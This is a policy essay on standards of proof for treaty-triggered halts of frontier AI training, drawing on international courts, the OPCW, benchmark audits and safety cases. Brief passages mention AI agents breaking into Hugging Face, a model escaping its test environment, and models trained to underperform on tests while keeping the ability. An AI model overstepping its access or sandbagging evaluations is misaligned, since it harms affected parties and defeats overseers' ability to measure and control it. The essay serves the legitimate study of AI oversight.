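Investigators of chemical attacks also use the "reasonable grounds" standard. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, examined a suspected April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Its fact-finding mission, which had no authority to name a culprit, reported in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. In 2023, a separate OPCW team set up to identify perpetrators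 reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force was responsible.

Findings of this kind can lead to penalties. In 2020 the team had used the same standard to blame Syria for three attacks in 2017, and the OPCW's executive council told Syria to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites connected with the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote. The suspension was a milder penalty than a halt on frontier training would be, and it followed another year of demands.

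### Rising standards at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, not states, requires more evidence as a case proceeds. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets the standards.

| Decision | Standard in the Rome Statute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | "reasonable basis to proceed" | Prosecutors collect evidence |
| Issue an arrest warrant | "reasonable grounds to believe" | Member states must arrest the suspect and hand them over |
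| Confirm the charges | "substantial grounds to believe" | The case goes to trial |
| Convict | "beyond reasonable doubt" | Prison for up to 30 years, or life in extreme cases |

Judges have sometimes disagreed about how far apart these standards are. In 2009 a panel of ICC judges refused to include genocide in an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's evidence. The appeals judges overturned this decision in 2010, holding that a prosecutor seeking an arrest warrant does not have to rule out every other reasonable explanation, since that would amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court then issued a second warrant that included genocide.

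A suspect arrested under the lower standard can spend years in detention without being convicted. Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, entered the court's custody in November 2011. Judges asked for more evidence before they confirmed the charges against him in 2014. The trial judges acquitted him in January 2019, after he had spent more than seven years in detention.

### Capability is different from guilt

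Most of these bodies were deciding what somebody had already done, whereas a trigger finding concerns what a model can do now and what may happen if training continues. A council in doubt can often ask for better evidence, because testers can give the model new problems. The court in the Corfu Channel case could not have the minelaying repeated. A council also doesn't have to infer a government's intentions, which caused most of the difficulty in the genocide cases.

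However, a council would have much less time than a court. The Gambia brought its case in November 2019 and won seven years later. The judgment in *Oil Platforms* came 15 years after the second American attack. Such late judgments can still establish responsibility and lead to compensation, but a finding that took seven years would come far too late to interrupt the feedback loop in AI research that MIRI fears.

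A trigger finding also need not accuse anyone. If the halt depends only on whether a model has a capability, a developer could have obeyed every rule and still have built the model that triggers it. Supporters of a low threshold can argue that courts demand so much evidence partly because their findings condemn someone. The Myanmar ruling established a state's responsibility and convicted no individual, yet Milanovic thinks the ICJ's "fully conclusive" standard has been practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since the ICJ cannot imprison anyone, the gravity of the accusation can explain such a high standard, but the threat of prison cannot.

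The court's practice gives this argument some support. In a Lund University thesis, Amanda Bills finds that the ICJ requires "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations, but applies a more flexible requirement of "sufficient" evidence in other cases. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission's treatment of compensation also fits, because the commission accepted weaker proof once it was no longer deciding who had done wrong. The Douma investigations do not fit, since the OPCW used the same standard, "reasonable grounds", whether or not it was naming a culprit. But that standard is already low, so the OPCW may have had little room to lower it when it was not assigning blame.

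The objection is that a halt would harm a state as much as a sanction would, even if the treaty doesn't call it one. An innocent state could have a stronger complaint than a guilty one, because it did nothing to deserve the loss. Under the hypothetical clause, the halt might have been triggered by another country's model.

The harm from a false alarm, *F*, can include both the material damage from an unnecessary halt and the damage to a state's reputation from a false accusation. Suppose that *F* is 10 and the harm from a missed trigger is 50. Under the rule from the previous section, the threshold is then 10/60, or about 17%. If the accusation accounts for 9 of the 10 units of *F*, removing it lowers the threshold to 1/51, or about 2%. If it accounts for only 1 unit, the threshold falls to 9/59, or about 15%.

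The second case seems closer to the truth for a large halt. A country with leading AI companies would probably care more about the lost training than about a finding that one of its models was too capable. The model's developers might even advertise such a finding. The absence of fault is therefore a good reason not to copy the ICJ's genocide standard, but it cannot by itself justify a very low threshold. The argument for halting training on a 2% or 5% probability must rest mainly on the harm a missed trigger could do.

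In practice, a capability finding could also involve blame. To show that a model has the capability, inspectors might have to show that its developer hid test results or that a government helped conceal a data centre. A treaty could separate these questions by requiring the council to have stronger evidence for finding a violation than for finding a capability. The wording of the capability finding would then matter, because saying that a developer "failed to disclose" a dangerous model is an accusation even if no penalty follows.

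### Which decision a halt resembles

In the Myanmar case, the duties to prevent and investigate genocide are closer parallels to a halt trigger than the finding of genocide itself. As Akin explains, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it knows, or should know, of a serious risk that someone will commit it. Its duty to investigate begins when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed genocide or a related act, such as incitement. Both duties require action well before anyone could prove genocide to the ICJ's satisfaction.

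Drafters could use the same approach by making the risk itself the trigger. A treaty could then require strong evidence and still allow a halt when the probability is low. Suppose a clause applied when there was "a serious risk" that a model could do AI research without human help, and defined a serious risk as a probability of at least 5%. If every expert on a panel put the probability between 10% and 40%, the council could be very confident that the clause applied. The same estimates would not justify finding that the model had the capability, even on a "more likely than not" standard.

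But the outcome would depend mostly on the definition. If it left out the 5%, governments would argue about the word "serious" instead of the standard of proof. Including the figure would shift the argument to whether the experts' estimates deserved any trust, and a clause that required strong evidence of the risk would give a reluctant government a way to resist a halt whenever the experts disagreed.

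Of the ICC's decisions, issuing an arrest warrant most resembles starting a halt, because judges do it before they have heard all the evidence and may do it to stop a suspect from continuing a crime. The Rome Statute requires reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The arrest must also appear necessary to prevent the suspect from continuing the crime, to ensure that the suspect appears in court, or to protect the investigation. A similar rule could require a halt council to explain why further tests or tighter security around the model would not be enough. The ICJ can also order temporary measures before it decides a case.

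Confirmation of charges is a poorer comparison because its main effect is to send a case to trial, and the council would hold no trials. A capability finding, unlike a conviction, need not express blame or be final, but a halt with no end date would begin to resemble a criminal sentence. The ICC allows a low standard for arrest because judges must later confirm the charges on stronger evidence, and until then they must review the suspect's detention at least every 120 days. Gbagbo's seven years in detention show how much harm is possible even with those protections. The comparison with arrest therefore supports starting a halt on reasonable grounds, but not continuing it for years on the same evidence.

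## Ways of writing the standard: numbers, words and fixed tests

If a treaty said only that a halt begins on "reasonable grounds", the council would have to decide what the phrase meant in each case. Drafters could instead write a probability into the text, list test results that start a halt automatically, or leave the judgement to a panel of experts. These choices can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

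Suppose the council is applying the invented clause about AI research. One team gives a model a hundred short research problems, and it does well enough for a positive result. Another team gives it several week-long, open-ended projects and gets a negative result. Both tests have the error rates of the earlier example, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors have unrelated causes. Before the testing, the council thought there was a 5% chance that the model had the capability.

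### A stated probability

The positive result multiplies the odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and the negative one multiplies them by 2/9 (20% divided by 90%). The odds become

(5/95) × 8 × (2/9) ≈ 0.094

which is a probability of about 8.6%. A treaty with a 5% threshold would start a halt, and one with a 10% threshold would not.

The number in the treaty fixes the standard of proof, but governments can still argue about the estimate. A government that started at 1% would end at 1.8% after the same two results, and one that started at 20% would end at 31%. Drafters could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance on a starting probability, even a crude one, for each class of model.

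Experts can learn to give useful numbers. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that their probabilities matched events closely. Those forecasts were easy to check against what later happened, but a council might never learn whether a model whose training it had stopped was dangerous.

### Words and the ranges behind them

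In 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Even lawyers interpret legal phrases differently. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked the judges of his court to put numbers on the standards they used. Their figures ranged from 76% to 95% for "beyond reasonable doubt" and from 60% to 75% for "clear and convincing".

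Proposals for AI thresholds have the same weakness. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) looks for capabilities with a "nontrivial likelihood" of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of causing more than $10 billion. The dollar amounts are exact, but readers have to guess the probabilities. Karnofsky also criticizes AI companies' thresholds for using phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". He thinks vague wording does little harm while models fail easy tests, because almost any reading would put them far from the threshold, but that it becomes a problem when they start to pass.

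Some organisations define each phrase they use for likelihood as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and the American intelligence agencies both do this, but their ranges differ.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
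| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% probability "likely", but the IPCC does not. Publishing a scale that defines such phrases doesn't ensure that people will use it. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries, who tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. A treaty that uses a probability phrase should therefore print the range in the same clause.

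Words can also make a low threshold harder to defend. In the hard case, the 8.6% probability that the model has the capability is "very unlikely" on both scales, but a treaty with a 5% threshold would still require governments to halt training. This can be the right decision, but a minister would struggle to defend halting training over something described as "very unlikely". The same estimate could be described as "a serious possibility", which would be easier to defend.

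If the treaty defined no range and said only "reasonable grounds to believe", a state that wanted the halt would cite the short problems and the developer would cite the week-long projects. Both positions would be defensible, and the decision would depend on who sat on the council.

### What a panel's median hides

A panel of experts could consider details that no formula includes, such as whether the model ran out of time on the long projects or made mistakes an engineer could easily fix. Suppose five of its nine members trust only the week-long projects and estimate 1.2%, while the other four trust only the short problems and estimate 30%. The median, or middle, estimate is 1.2%, so training continues under a 5% threshold. If one member of the majority changes sides, the median rises to 30% and training stops.

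If all nine members had said 1.2%, the median would have been the same, but the council would have had much better reason to let training continue. The average differs between the two panels, at 1.2% for the united one and 14% for the divided one. It is also the better guide to expected harm if the council has no reason to trust some members more than others. But a single member can distort it. If eight members say 1% and a government's loyal appointee says 100%, the average is 12%.

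Dropping the highest and lowest estimates before averaging would prevent this. The council should still see every estimate and the reasons for it, because members may disagree about different things. Some may doubt a test, while others accept both results but think a model that needs a person to choose the topic doesn't meet the clause. More testing could settle the first dispute but not the second.

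President Obama faced a similar spread in 2011, when intelligence officials gave him estimates ranging from about 30% to 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama called the odds fifty-fifty and ordered the raid. He could decide alone how to treat the disagreement, but a council of rival governments would need a rule for it in advance.

The panel should estimate the risk but should not also decide whether to halt training. If it did both, its members could adjust their probabilities to get the result they want. Zheng Youde, in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), distinguishes observed facts, such as a model escaping from its test environment, from judgements about risk and from the decision whether to pause development.

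### A fixed list of test results

Automatic triggers leave the least room for bargaining after the event. Zhao Quan, in *特朗普习近平应在AI问题上协调一致*, wants governments to draft rules now, so that the rules are ready when a monitoring body confirms warning signals chosen in advance. With a fixed list of tests, the monitoring body would only have to compare scores with pass marks.

In the hard case, the outcome depends on whether the list requires one positive result or two. If 50 of 1,000 models like the one in question have the capability, a rule that requires only one positive ("any") would catch 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 180 of the other 950. A rule that requires both ("all") would catch 32 and wrongly flag about 10. Negotiators who think they have avoided arguing about probability therefore still set a standard of proof when they choose between "any" and "all", perhaps without noticing.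 With a 5% prior, "any" gives the same decisions as a probability threshold anywhere between 0.3% and 8.6%, and "all" the same as one between 8.6% and 77%.

Two tests can give different results without contradicting each other. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Testers would also design cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that passes a cheap test but fails the limit eval has only some of the necessary skills, so the council should follow the harder test. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous capability, but no better test is available, and Karnofsky argues that decision-makers should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Limit evals are slow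 and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for models that pass the cheap tests.

All of this assumes that the tests are sound, and recent audits give drafters little reason to rely on that. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The unofficial wiki systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350.

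According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly unchanged. The faulty version was therefore still adequate for judging which model is best at mathematics, but not for a treaty with a fixed pass mark, where the halt depends on the score itself. If the pass mark were 80% and the corrections raised a model's score from 76% to 84%, the council would have missed a trigger for as long as it used the faulty version.

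SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had more serious flaws. A model changes a project's code, and automated checks decide whether the change works. OpenAI paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those roughly 82 problems alone make up 16% of it. A model whose correct solutions failed all 82 could score no more than 84%, so it would not set off a trigger at 90%.

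OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass even a faulty check, so the benchmark could overrate that model and underrate a capable one that hasn't. A panel that knew about these flaws could allow for them, but an automatic trigger would use the uncorrected score.

### Teaching to the test, and replacing it

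Developers normally want high scores, but under a treaty they would want their models to stay below the pass mark, and a published list would show them which tasks the models should fail. They could leave similar material out of the training data, or train a model to do badly on those tasks while keeping the underlying ability. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

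Keeping the tests secret would make this harder, but developers then could not tell how close they were to a halt. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of task, some examples and the pass mark, and to draw new problems for each test. The treaty body should also pay for the problems itself. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, and would have a conflict of interest if a result on that benchmark could halt its training.

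Since some tests will stop working anyway, the list belongs in an annex that the parties can change without renegotiating the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for its lists of controlled chemicals. A change that the OPCW's executive council recommends passes unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case all the members decide. The members added the Novichok nerve agents this way, but the change took effect about 20 months after it was first proposed in October 2018.

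An AI test could become useless long before that. Epoch AI took a month to correct FrontierMath after its first warning, and during that month nobody had reliable scores. A treaty could deal with this by approving spare tests in advance and sending doubtful cases to the panel until a spare is ready. Scores on the old and new tests may not be comparable, so testers should run the same older models on both and set the new pass mark so that the same models pass. The annex should also stop a government from discrediting a test just because its own model has passed. A halt already under way could continue unless the error was large enough to have changed the result that triggered it.

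### Graded levels or a single line

Liu Chong doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology is changing so fast. He directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. After the September summit, he proposed replacing abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, according to *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report based on South China Morning Post coverage. China and the United States would first agree on common terms and criteria, including how much autonomy is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents, and when a growing risk should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model parameters or change its industrial policy.

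Some of the groundwork exists. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025) reports that Chinese and American experts exchanged definitions of nine risk terms in Munich in February 2025, though each side wrote its own. China's latest AI safety framework, as Zheng describes it, grades risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of use. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* mentions a framework from the Emirati company G42 that increases scrutiny as capabilities cross set thresholds.

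Levels would handle the hard case well. Suppose a probability below 2% required nothing, 2% to 10% required new tests and a delay to any larger training run, and above 10% required a halt. At 8.6%, the developer would have to delay its next larger run while the testers found out why their results differed. Two governments with estimates of 4% and 6% would agree on this response, but under a single threshold at 5% they would disagree about whether to halt frontier training.

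The World Health Organization's experience supports Liu. In January 2020 its emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, partly because the choice was all or nothing, and the committee asked the organisation to consider an intermediate level of alert. The organisation declared an emergency a week later. If an intermediate level had existed, the committee might have agreed on some response at its first meeting.

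The case for a single line is that rivals can more easily see when someone has crossed it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies can keep to a rule of "no gas" more easily than to one of "some gas", because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Levels raise similar questions at every step. A government that wants to avoid a halt can argue for the level below, and then for milder measures within that level. A scale can also stay at its upper levels. The United States had a five-colour scale for terrorist threats from 2002 to 2011 and never used the two lowest colours.

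Not everyone at CICIR opposes red lines. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, suggests in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that a multilateral framework could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines around it. Those lines would restrain rivalry between states, so the suggestion doesn't directly contradict Liu's view of AI capabilities. The US and Chinese governments haven't chosen between the approaches. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of their meeting adds little detail.

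Liu's system would still need at least one fixed threshold, because the parties would have to agree on when to stop training. A treaty could use levels for the milder measures and a single published probability for the halt. This would answer much of his objection about the pace of change, since the parties could replace the tests in the annex while keeping the same probability. Governments would still find it harder to tell whether this threshold had been crossed than whether a limit on computation had, because two governments can look at the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether the probability is 9% or 11%.

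## Who has to prove what

When governments disagree about the same test results, the burden of proof determines what happens. Lawyers divide this burden into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. A treaty could assign these duties to different parties.

Developers are the obvious choice to produce the evidence, since they hold the model, the logs and the earlier test results. The state that wants a halt could still have to convince the council. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain kept the burden of proof, although Albania's control of the evidence made that burden easier to meet.

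A developer that chooses which records to hand over can mislead the council without lying. Suppose it runs the test from the earlier example, which misses 20% of capable models, five times with unrelated errors. If the model has the capability, the chance of at least one negative result is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and the developer could submit only that result. The duty to hand over records should therefore cover every attempt.

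The burden of persuasion matters less if the treaty states a probability, because requiring a developer to show with 95% confidence that a capability is absent is almost the same as requiring its opponent to show at least a 5% chance that it is present. But the burden still affects what the parties do beforehand. If a state must prove that danger is more likely than not, a developer that runs no tests leaves the council with its 5% prior, and training continues. If the developer must prove safety, it has a reason to pay for good tests.

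### An evenly balanced case

Suppose the standard is "more likely than not", and the council concludes there is exactly a 50% chance that a model can do AI research without human help. Training continues if the treaty body or another state must prove danger, but stops if the developer or its government must prove safety.

Drafters could also use a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands until the other side disproves it. For example, the treaty might presume that any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has the capability. Inspectors can measure computation fairly easily, so the argument would start from a fact both sides accept.

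The presumption's effect on the balanced case depends on which duty it shifts. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers many civil cases, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays where it was. A developer with credible evidence that its model failed a test would meet that duty. The state seeking the halt would then have to persuade the council, and a 50% chance would not be enough. Drafters who want the balanced case to end in a halt must write that the developer has to persuade the council.

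| Rule | Evenly balanced evidence | Developer produces nothing, and the council knows only the scale of training |
|---|---|---|
| The regime must prove danger | Training continues | Training continues |
| The developer or its state must prove safety | Training stops | Training stops |
| Scale creates a presumption, and the developer must produce evidence | Training continues | Training stops |
| Scale creates a presumption, and the developer must persuade | Training stops | Training stops |

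The third rule is an attractive compromise because a developer can't win by staying silent, but a weak test might be enough to defeat the presumption. A treaty that used this rule would need to specify the minimum evidence needed to defeat the presumption, such as complete logs and a test by outsiders.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit that works a little like a presumption. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People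 must remain in control of the future*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

Under this proposal, a developer at the limit would have to show that its monitoring works, whatever the model's exact capabilities. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be. Perplexity is also harder to compare across models than computation, because it varies with the text testers choose and with how each model splits text into pieces.

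A voting rule can assign the burden of persuasion without mentioning proof. When a council of 12 splits six to six, training continues if a halt requires a majority and stops if continuing requires one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran required a vote to continue sanctions relief. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give a rival that much power over its own AI industry.

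### Convincing tests or affirmative evidence

The March 2025 review by Scholefield and colleagues contrasts Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to prove safety. The original texts are less directly opposed than the review suggests.

Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) asks the reader to imagine running an AI company whose models pass harder and harder tests. The models pass a difficult biology exam, then correct faulty laboratory procedures, then help novices with laboratory work. Each time, critics can still reasonably doubt that the model could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon. Righetti worries that models will match experts on every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify something as costly as a pause.

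Righetti suggests starting from a test that people would find convincing and working backwards. In his ideal experiment, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory resembling one in a garage, and might have three months. Righetti admits that people could still argue about the result, for instance over whether a 5% success rate was alarming enough. One reader asked what would happen if both groups usually succeeded. The answer in the comments was that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would do little about it.

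In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) objects that companies' voluntary safety policies, which rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, treat AI as safe until auditors show otherwise, whereas other high-risk industries must provide evidence of safety. (The review credits the paper to Miotti and Wasil, but its current version names only Miotti.) He would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP outside a single international laboratory. Below that limit but above a lower "danger threshold", developers could train a model only after convincing regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. This requirement is close to the last rule in the table and resembles the strictest versions of the precautionary principle in environmental law.

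Miotti's examples of suitable evidence include showing how a model reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But he concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If he is right, his rule would in effect ban training above the danger threshold until the science improves. Miotti might welcome that, but governments should understand this effect before agreeing to the rule.

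In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators set a maximum risk for each kind of harm and require developers to show that they are below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society had not prepared for. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. They acknowledge that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that would add much to a developer's case.

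A limit of 1 in 100,000 may be achievable. Suppose the prior probability that a model has the capability is 5%, and a model with the capability leads to disaster one time in a hundred. The risk before testing is then 1 in 2,000. To bring it below 1 in 100,000, the developer must lower the probability of the capability to under 0.1%, which would take three negative results on the earlier test. This calculation requires the three tests to have unrelated errors, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess.

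Reactor safety is the usual comparison, but its risk limits are easy to misread. Miotti describes an American rule that a reactor must have less than a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain that the similar figure for accidents means 0.1% of certain other risks people already face, not a 0.1% probability of an accident. Reactor engineers also have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have nothing similar for dangerous capabilities.

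Righetti mostly predicts what will persuade people, although in a footnote he cites the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Miotti answers that waiting for proof of danger defeats the purpose if the danger is extinction. A treaty could partly satisfy both by agreeing on a convincing test in advance and making developers pay for it. If the trial took three months, developers would also have to hold off training until it ended, instead of training while everyone waits.

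This arrangement depends on Righetti's claim that a model that fails a test is probably safe, but his footnotes qualify this claim. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the human experts could use tools and the models could not, so he acknowledges that the models might have done much better with web search or further training. He also cites work by Google's security researchers in which scores on one kind of software vulnerability rose from 2% to 71% with a newer model and better tools. Failing a test is therefore good evidence only about that model when it is used in roughly the way the testers used it.

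### Safety cases

Developers would usually present this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also applies the idea to development, including training.

For the research clause, the main claim might be that a model cannot do AI research without human help, even with certain tools and a certain amount of computing time. Supporting claims would be that the test projects resemble real research, that the model failed them, and that the testers drew out its full ability. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if a critic refutes any of them. A test score reported alone leaves these steps unstated. One of them, according to *What AI evaluations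 for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), is the premise that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it.

Developers need a different argument once a model has the capability. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that arguments from inability would fail within a year. Developers would then have to show that monitoring and other countermeasures stop a capable model from doing harm. Like other safeguards, these measures would help the developer's case only under a clause about unacceptable risk.

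OpenAI has begun to ask for such arguments before training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.) Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

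The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. As 卜淑情 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This puts a heavy burden of persuasion on the training team, which must convince even the most worried reviewer. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that models needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release.

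However, all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, which has not offered outsiders the same power. A week before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for frontier AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, and that national governments would decide whether to adopt them. An international council with power over training would need much more than these standards.

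A safety case can also look better than the thinking behind it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that when people are short of time and use AI to write documents, a coherent case no longer shows that anybody understands the system. They propose asking decision-makers to explain the case, predict what would follow from it, challenge it, and list what they do not understand. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on an argument about superintelligence, but have not yet tested it on real decision-makers. A halt council could start by questioning the developer's engineers in person.

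### Acting on "cannot rule out"

AI companies have sometimes acted before they had proof that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, then its strictest in use, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic strengthened its protection against theft of the model's parameters, added filters for dangerous requests about weapons, and released the model.

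OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI released it with additional monitoring and refusal training. In February 2026 OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The system card describes this rating as precautionary too, because OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model warranted it but could not rule it out. OpenAI released the model with more monitoring and restricted access to some advanced security uses.

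On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the evidence as preliminary. The company was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

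OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. The company's largest planned run would stay on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models act as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September the company designated Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI therefore paused some training partly because of a possible cyber capability, but still went ahead with the release after confirming that capability.

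"Cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning as a standard, because strictly speaking nobody can rule out anything with a probability above zero. The companies seem to have meant that the probability was too high to ignore, but a treaty would need to set a numerical threshold for that probability.

The companies' decisions are also weak precedents for a halt, because most of them led to less disruptive measures. Suppose a missed trigger causes 500 units of harm, an unnecessary halt causes 50, and unnecessary safeguards cause 1. If either measure would prevent all the harm from a missed trigger, the basic rule justifies the safeguards above a probability of 0.2% and the halt only above 9%. At 3%, a company that adds safeguards and a council that refuses to order a halt could both be right. Each company also chose its own tests and response, so none had to convince a rival.

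### Proving a negative

Developers may object that no set of tests can prove a model will never do something dangerous, and that a hostile council could keep demanding more tests. Iraq's failure to prove before the 2003 invasion that it had disarmed is a warning about such demands.

The usual reply is to ask for a claim limited to specified tasks and resources. A developer might have to show that its model, with certain tools and a fixed computing budget per attempt, succeeds on fewer than 1% of tasks of a given kind. Suppose the treaty body draws 300 of these tasks at random and the model fails them all. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

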